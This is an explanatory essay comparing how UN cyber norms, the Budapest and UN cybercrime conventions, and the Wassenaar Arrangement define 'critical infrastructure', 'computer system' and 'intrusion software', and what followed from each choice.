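Governments have negotiated about computers and networks for much longer than about AI, and three of their agreements treat technical terms differently. UN members agreed not to harm one another's "critical infrastructure" but left each government to decide what that includes. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime defines a "computer system" so broadly that its members could later apply the term to smartphones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, adopted a detailed definition of "intrusion software" that also covered the daily work of many people who protect computers.

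### "Information security" and the security of technology

Russia brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 1998 under the name "information security". Russia, China and several other governments use the phrase to mean protecting computer systems and also protecting society from harmful content. The United States and European governments have preferred "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks and data against intrusion and damage. A foreign website that urges people to protest can threaten information security in the Russian sense, but it isn't a cybersecurity problem unless somebody breaks into a system.

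UN negotiators found wording that accommodates both narrow and broad views of security. A working group open to all states, which met from 2021 to 2025, dealt with "security of and in the use of" information and communications technologies (ICTs). The "security of" ICTs concerns the machines, while security "in the use of" them can include what people do with the machines, such as spreading propaganda. According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), an automatic summary of the talks, Iran complained in July 2025 that the draft report's section on threats concentrated on the "security of ICT" and neglected "security in use of ICTs". The final report includes both ransomware and governments' "covert information campaigns".

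The name of the group's permanent successor is a similar compromise. France gave up its preferred name, "Programme of Action", and proposed a "Global Mechanism to Advance Responsible State Behavior in the Use of ICTs". The final name combines most of this wording with the title of the UN's older agenda item, on "developments in the field of ICTs in the context of international security". Neither part contains the term "information security" or "cybersecurity". NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report by a Russian association, nevertheless describes the new body's first session as a discussion of "international information security".

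### Critical infrastructure, as each state defines it

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states wrote eleven voluntary norms for governments' behaviour in cyberspace. Three concern critical infrastructure, and *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the final report of a UN General Assembly working group, repeats them. Under norm (f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. Under norm (g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure, and under norm (h), they should help other states whose critical infrastructure comes under attack.

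Norm (f) applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government can answer an accusation by arguing that its operation was lawful. Ukraine left these words out when it restated the norm in July 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

The norms don't define critical infrastructure. In 2021, the first UN working group open to all states agreed that each state has the "prerogative" to decide which infrastructure it designates as critical. Its successor's 2025 report repeats this twice. Governments use this freedom in different ways, as they explained in the July 2026 debate.

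How four states approach critical infrastructure

| State | Approach |
|---|---|
| Ghana | Names 13 sectors under its Cybersecurity Act |
| South Africa | Applies a general test: whether the infrastructure is vital for the economy, national security, public safety and essential services |
| Canada | Puts new duties on designated operators in finance, telecommunications and energy |
| Vanuatu | Wants other states to affirm that disaster warning and relief systems qualify |

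This freedom makes the norm easy to adapt. Tonga could apply it to undersea cables and Vanuatu to an early warning network without asking anyone to amend the text. Brazil attributed the norms' continued relevance to drafters who had focused "on actions rather than on specific technologies". That explanation is reasonable, but wording also lasts longer when nobody has to rule on what it means.

Vanuatu's request for other governments' affirmation suggests that its own designation of critical infrastructure is not enough. Suppose a foreign intelligence service disables a server in Vanuatu that sends cyclone warnings by text message. Vanuatu can say that the server was critical infrastructure, and the foreign government can reply that it looked like any other telecommunications equipment. No UN body resolves such disputes. States do not have to publish their designations, and a published list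 could help attackers choose targets.

### What the working group settled, and what followed

The working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. States reaffirmed the eleven norms, created the permanent Global Mechanism and gave it two thematic groups, one on specific threats and the other on helping countries build capacity. They did not agree on any new norms. They did not finish a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing norms, and asked the Global Mechanism to continue working on it.

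To reach consensus, the Chair left the checklist out of the draft he circulated two days before adoption, which he had cut from 45 pages to 28. According to Digital Watch, the United States, Britain, Malawi and others regretted the omission. The Chair told delegates "mea maxima culpa" but said the cuts were necessary for an overall balance. Several African and Arab delegations had lost a proposed group on international law, which the United States refused to accept because it feared other states would use it to promote binding rules. Bean's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* called the agreement a significant breakthrough but said it fell short on implementing the norms.

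The Global Mechanism also works by consensus. Its organisational meeting in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. By the first full session in July, the members had agreed on the agenda. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports in its summary *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) that the Chair chose Australia and Egypt to lead the group on threats, which will focus on critical infrastructure. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states that wanted the members to make such appointments.

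The July session produced 324 statements but no definition of critical infrastructure and no finished checklist. Most speakers who discussed the norms wanted to carry out the existing ones before writing more. China asked for new norms on AI and data security, among other subjects, and Cuba wanted a binding treaty, arguing that voluntary norms depend on political will. Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is binding and Russia had violated it anyway. The Chair asked delegations to be flexible before the thematic groups meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, warning that consensus could not become "an endless negotiation over every word" (United Nations).

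No UN body appears to have found any state in breach of norm (f), and the Global Mechanism has no procedure for doing so. Ukraine accused Russia of attacking its energy, telecommunications and transport systems, and Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacking critical infrastructure and civilian services. Russia called the accusations against it baseless. Governments that make accusations can decide for themselves how to respond, and the EU has a procedure for publicly naming those responsible and taking diplomatic measures against them.

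A better definition would have done little to resolve these disputes, since an electricity network is critical infrastructure by any standard. The accused governments can still deny that they carried out the attack or argue that it was lawful. Norm (h) has had more visible success. After ransomware encrypted Tonga's national health information system in 2025, other countries quickly sent help. Tonga said their response embodied the spirit of the norms. They might have helped anyway, but the norm gave Tonga an agreed basis for asking.

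### How a phone became a "computer system"

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001, requires its members to criminalize hacking and related acts. Article 1 defines a computer system as any device, or group of connected devices, that "pursuant to a program, performs automatic processing of data". The treaty's explanatory report adds that "automatic" means without direct human intervention. A device therefore qualifies by what it does, regardless of its appearance or name.

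The drafters mostly had desktop and mainframe computers in mind, but phones soon began to do the same work. At its first meeting in March 2006, the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the states that have ratified the treaty, discussed whether phones counted as computer systems. According to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019), the committee reasoned that modern mobile phones can produce, process and transmit data, for example by sending email. When they do, they are processing "computer data" as the treaty defines it, and are therefore acting as a computer system. In December 2012 the committee published this view in a guidance note and extended it to smartphones, tablets "or similar".

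Guidance notes do not bind judges, and prosecutors have to rely on national law because the treaty does not itself create punishable crimes. But many national laws borrow the treaty's terms. If a man is accused of breaking into his former partner's phone and his lawyer argues that a phone is not a computer system, the judge can consult the treaty behind the statute and its members' understanding of the term. The committee describes its notes as "the common understanding of the Parties", so a court could treat them as evidence of a later agreement on meaning under the Vienna rules. The Commission's guidelines on AI systems carry less weight as evidence of agreement because one institution wrote them.

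The note cannot make up for a badly worded statute. Criminal courts should not stretch a law beyond its words to convict someone, so a country whose statute covered only "desktop computers" would have to amend it to cover other devices. A broad statute may not need the note. In *United States v. Kramer* (2011), an American appeals court held that a basic mobile phone was a "computer" under federal law, although the defendant had used it only for calls and text messages. The federal definition covers high-speed devices that process data and excludes a few items, such as pocket calculators.

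A broad definition is less risky in the Budapest Convention than in the EU's AI Act. A washing machine with a programmed chip is probably a computer system under Article 1 of the Convention, but this places no duties on its maker or owner. The term mainly identifies what the offences protect, and a prosecutor still has to prove the rest of the offence, such as that the accused acted intentionally and "without right". Under the AI Act, a company may have to test and document a product because it meets the definition.

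By November 2025 the committee had adopted 14 guidance notes (Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025)). The note on botnets, networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over, shows how the committee avoids defining each new threat in the treaty by going through the existing offences one by one. Building a botnet involves illegal access to other people's computers, and using one to overwhelm a website interferes with a computer system, so the committee could conclude that the treaty covers botnets without an amendment.

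Guidance works less well when states disagree about the rule itself. Article 32 lets police obtain data stored in another member state without that state's permission if the data is public, or if a person with lawful authority over it consents. The drafters could not agree on other situations, so they chose neither to authorise nor to forbid them. A 2014 guidance note gives the example of a suspect who voluntarily lets the police read a mailbox open on his phone. The note does not cover what happens if he refuses, because the states had not agreed on a rule for that case.

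### What the UN cybercrime convention copied

The General Assembly adopted a worldwide cybercrime convention without a vote in December 2024, after negotiations that Russia had started. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Its drafters replaced "computer system" with "information and communications technology system", but otherwise followed the Budapest Convention's wording closely.

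Definitions in the two conventions

| Subject | Budapest, 2001 | UN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Process data automatically under a program | The same, but they also gather and store data |
| Data | Facts, information or concepts in a form a computer can process | Nearly the same |
| Service provider | Offers communication services, or handles data for such a service or its users | Nearly the same |
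| Emergency | Defined only in a 2022 protocol, as a risk to a person's life or safety | The same as in the protocol |
| Serious crime | Not defined | Carries a maximum sentence of at least four years |

Read literally, the UN definition of a device is slightly narrower because it requires the device to gather and store data as well as process it. This should rarely matter, since almost any device that processes data has to store some of it briefly.

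Russia argued that the definition of a service provider copied from the Budapest Convention was outdated. The second part of the definition covers companies only if they handle data for a communication service or its users, so Russia thought many newer online services would fall outside it. Iran, Vietnam and Mauritania agreed. The United States replied that it could not tell what wording they were proposing, according to Digital Watch's *(11th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). Russia also offered to add an explanatory note limiting a broader definition, but the final text stayed close to the Budapest version. Without a body that issues guidance as the Budapest committee does, national courts may have to decide whether, for example, an online game with a chat function qualifies.

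Some delegates at the same session misunderstood a definition inherited from earlier treaties. Nigeria thought that "maximum" in the definition of a serious crime was a typing error for "minimum", and Yemen agreed. If a country punishes fraud with one to five years in prison, fraud is a serious crime under the actual wording because the maximum exceeds four years, but it would not be under Nigeria's version because the minimum is only one year. Iran pointed out that the phrase came from earlier UN treaties on crime. The Democratic Republic of the Congo complained of being "a little lost" without a French text, and the Chair replied that informal talks took place only in English.

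India wanted the definition of an emergency to include a risk to "critical information infrastructure". Russia, Egypt, Pakistan and several others supported it. Pakistan saw no need to define the term because national law would decide what it covered. New Zealand, Switzerland and Liechtenstein opposed the addition, and Liechtenstein expected every state to define such infrastructure differently. The final definition does not include India's addition.

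Pakistan's approach was the one all states had accepted for the voluntary norms. It was harder to accept in a treaty, because one government's definition of critical infrastructure could then affect what it asked police in another country to do. The convention does let a state impose heavier penalties under its own law for attacks on critical information infrastructure, since differences between national definitions do little harm to other governments in that case.

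### How "intrusion software" caught security researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, and each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law. That December they added "intrusion software" to the lists. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the new control was meant to require a licence for such sales.

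Under the definition, the software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. This describes spyware fairly accurately, but it also accurately describes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Researchers routinely write exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

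The drafters had tried to limit the damage. They excluded some tools by name, including debuggers, which programmers use to find errors. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, but not the software itself, so that somebody with an infected laptop could travel without a licence. In export law, "technology" includes technical information, so a researcher's explanation of how to exploit a flaw could qualify.

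Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and sends the company a working exploit with an explanation. Published information was exempt from licensing, but careful researchers keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. She would therefore have been more likely to need a licence if she followed this good practice than if she published the flaw immediately, when criminals could still use it.

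In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the control. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, and it was particularly strict on products that used previously unknown flaws. Security companies and researchers sent more than 200 comments, nearly all critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague in the same American office can also count as an export, which was a serious problem for international security teams. The department withdrew the draft for revision within months.

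The United States then asked the other members to change the control, but its first attempt, in 2016, largely failed because every member had to agree. For the next round, the American delegation included outside specialists such as Katie Moussouris, who had run programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to get a flaw fixed ("vulnerability disclosure") or to deal with an attack ("cyber incident response"). They also narrowed the control on software to tools that generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, and exempted products that only provide basic updates.

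Effect of the 2017 correction

| Item sent abroad | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| System for installing spyware on suspects' phones | Controlled | Controlled |
| Unpublished explanation of a flaw, for the manufacturer | Controlled | Exempt |
| The same explanation, for a broker who resells flaws | Controlled | Controlled |
| Commercial tool that tests networks with real exploits | Controlled | Usually still controlled |

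The Wassenaar Arrangement's members hardly changed the definition of intrusion software. They distinguished researchers from brokers by the purpose of the exchange, because the technical content they exchange can be identical. The Budapest Convention had dealt with the same problem in 2001. Its Article 6 covers devices and programs designed mainly for computer crime, but excludes making or possessing them for purposes such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

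Professional exploit developers could probably have identified the problem quickly. The officials who negotiated the control knew export law and the spyware trade, but they worked in closed meetings where few security researchers could comment. The lack of researchers only partly explains what went wrong. The American draft was stricter than the agreed text required, and some European authorities applied much the same words with fewer complaints. The United States also learned the scale of the problem because it asked for public comments before acting, whereas the EU had put the control into force at the end of 2014 with much less debate.

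The Global Mechanism risks repeating this mistake. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or study attacks. The thematic groups may still hear from outside experts because their meetings are "informal", but states have not defined that word either and disagree about whom it allows them to invite.

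### Interpreters, corrections and courts

How the three terms worked in practice

| | Critical infrastructure | Computer system | Intrusion software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets it | Each state | The parties' committee and national courts | Mostly national licensing authorities |
| First joint clarification or correction | 2021, confirming that each state decides | 2006, in writing from 2012 | 2017 |
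| What happens before then | States apply their own views | Courts can apply the broad wording | Exporters need licences or stop sharing |
| Domestic courts | Apply national infrastructure laws, but not the norm | Apply it through criminal law | Can apply it through export law, but seldom need to |

The term "computer system" was clarified in 2006 and "intrusion software" was corrected in 2017, each a little over four years after the original text was adopted. The delay did far less harm under the Budapest Convention, because its definition already covered phones and a court could convict somebody who hacked one in 2004 if national law used similar words. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, researchers in countries that had adopted the control had to apply for licences, rely on a lenient official or keep their findings to themselves. The chemical weapons schedules also took time to correct,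 but the general purpose criterion covered poisons missing from the lists. Wassenaar had no similar rule to protect researchers from an entry that was too broad.

Courts also hear only some kinds of dispute. A person facing prison for hacking has a strong reason to argue about what a computer system is, and the judge has to answer. But a researcher who is unsure about an export licence can decide not to send an email, and a company can withdraw from an event, as Hewlett-Packard did from a Tokyo hacking contest in 2015 because of the export rules. These decisions leave few court records, so officials may not learn that a definition is causing harm unless they ask the people it affects.

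In their 2025 report, UN members returned to the trade in tools for breaking into computers, expressing concern about its growth. They emphasised that such tools can have lawful uses, and some proposed steps to ensure that their sale and use comply with international law. The report does not define the tools, so it cannot mistakenly restrict researchers, but it also does not require spyware companies to apply for licences. National courts cannot make up for a missing international duty. A South African judge can decide whether a power station falls under the country's 2019 law on critical infrastructure, but the ruling would not oblige another government's hackers to leave the station alone.
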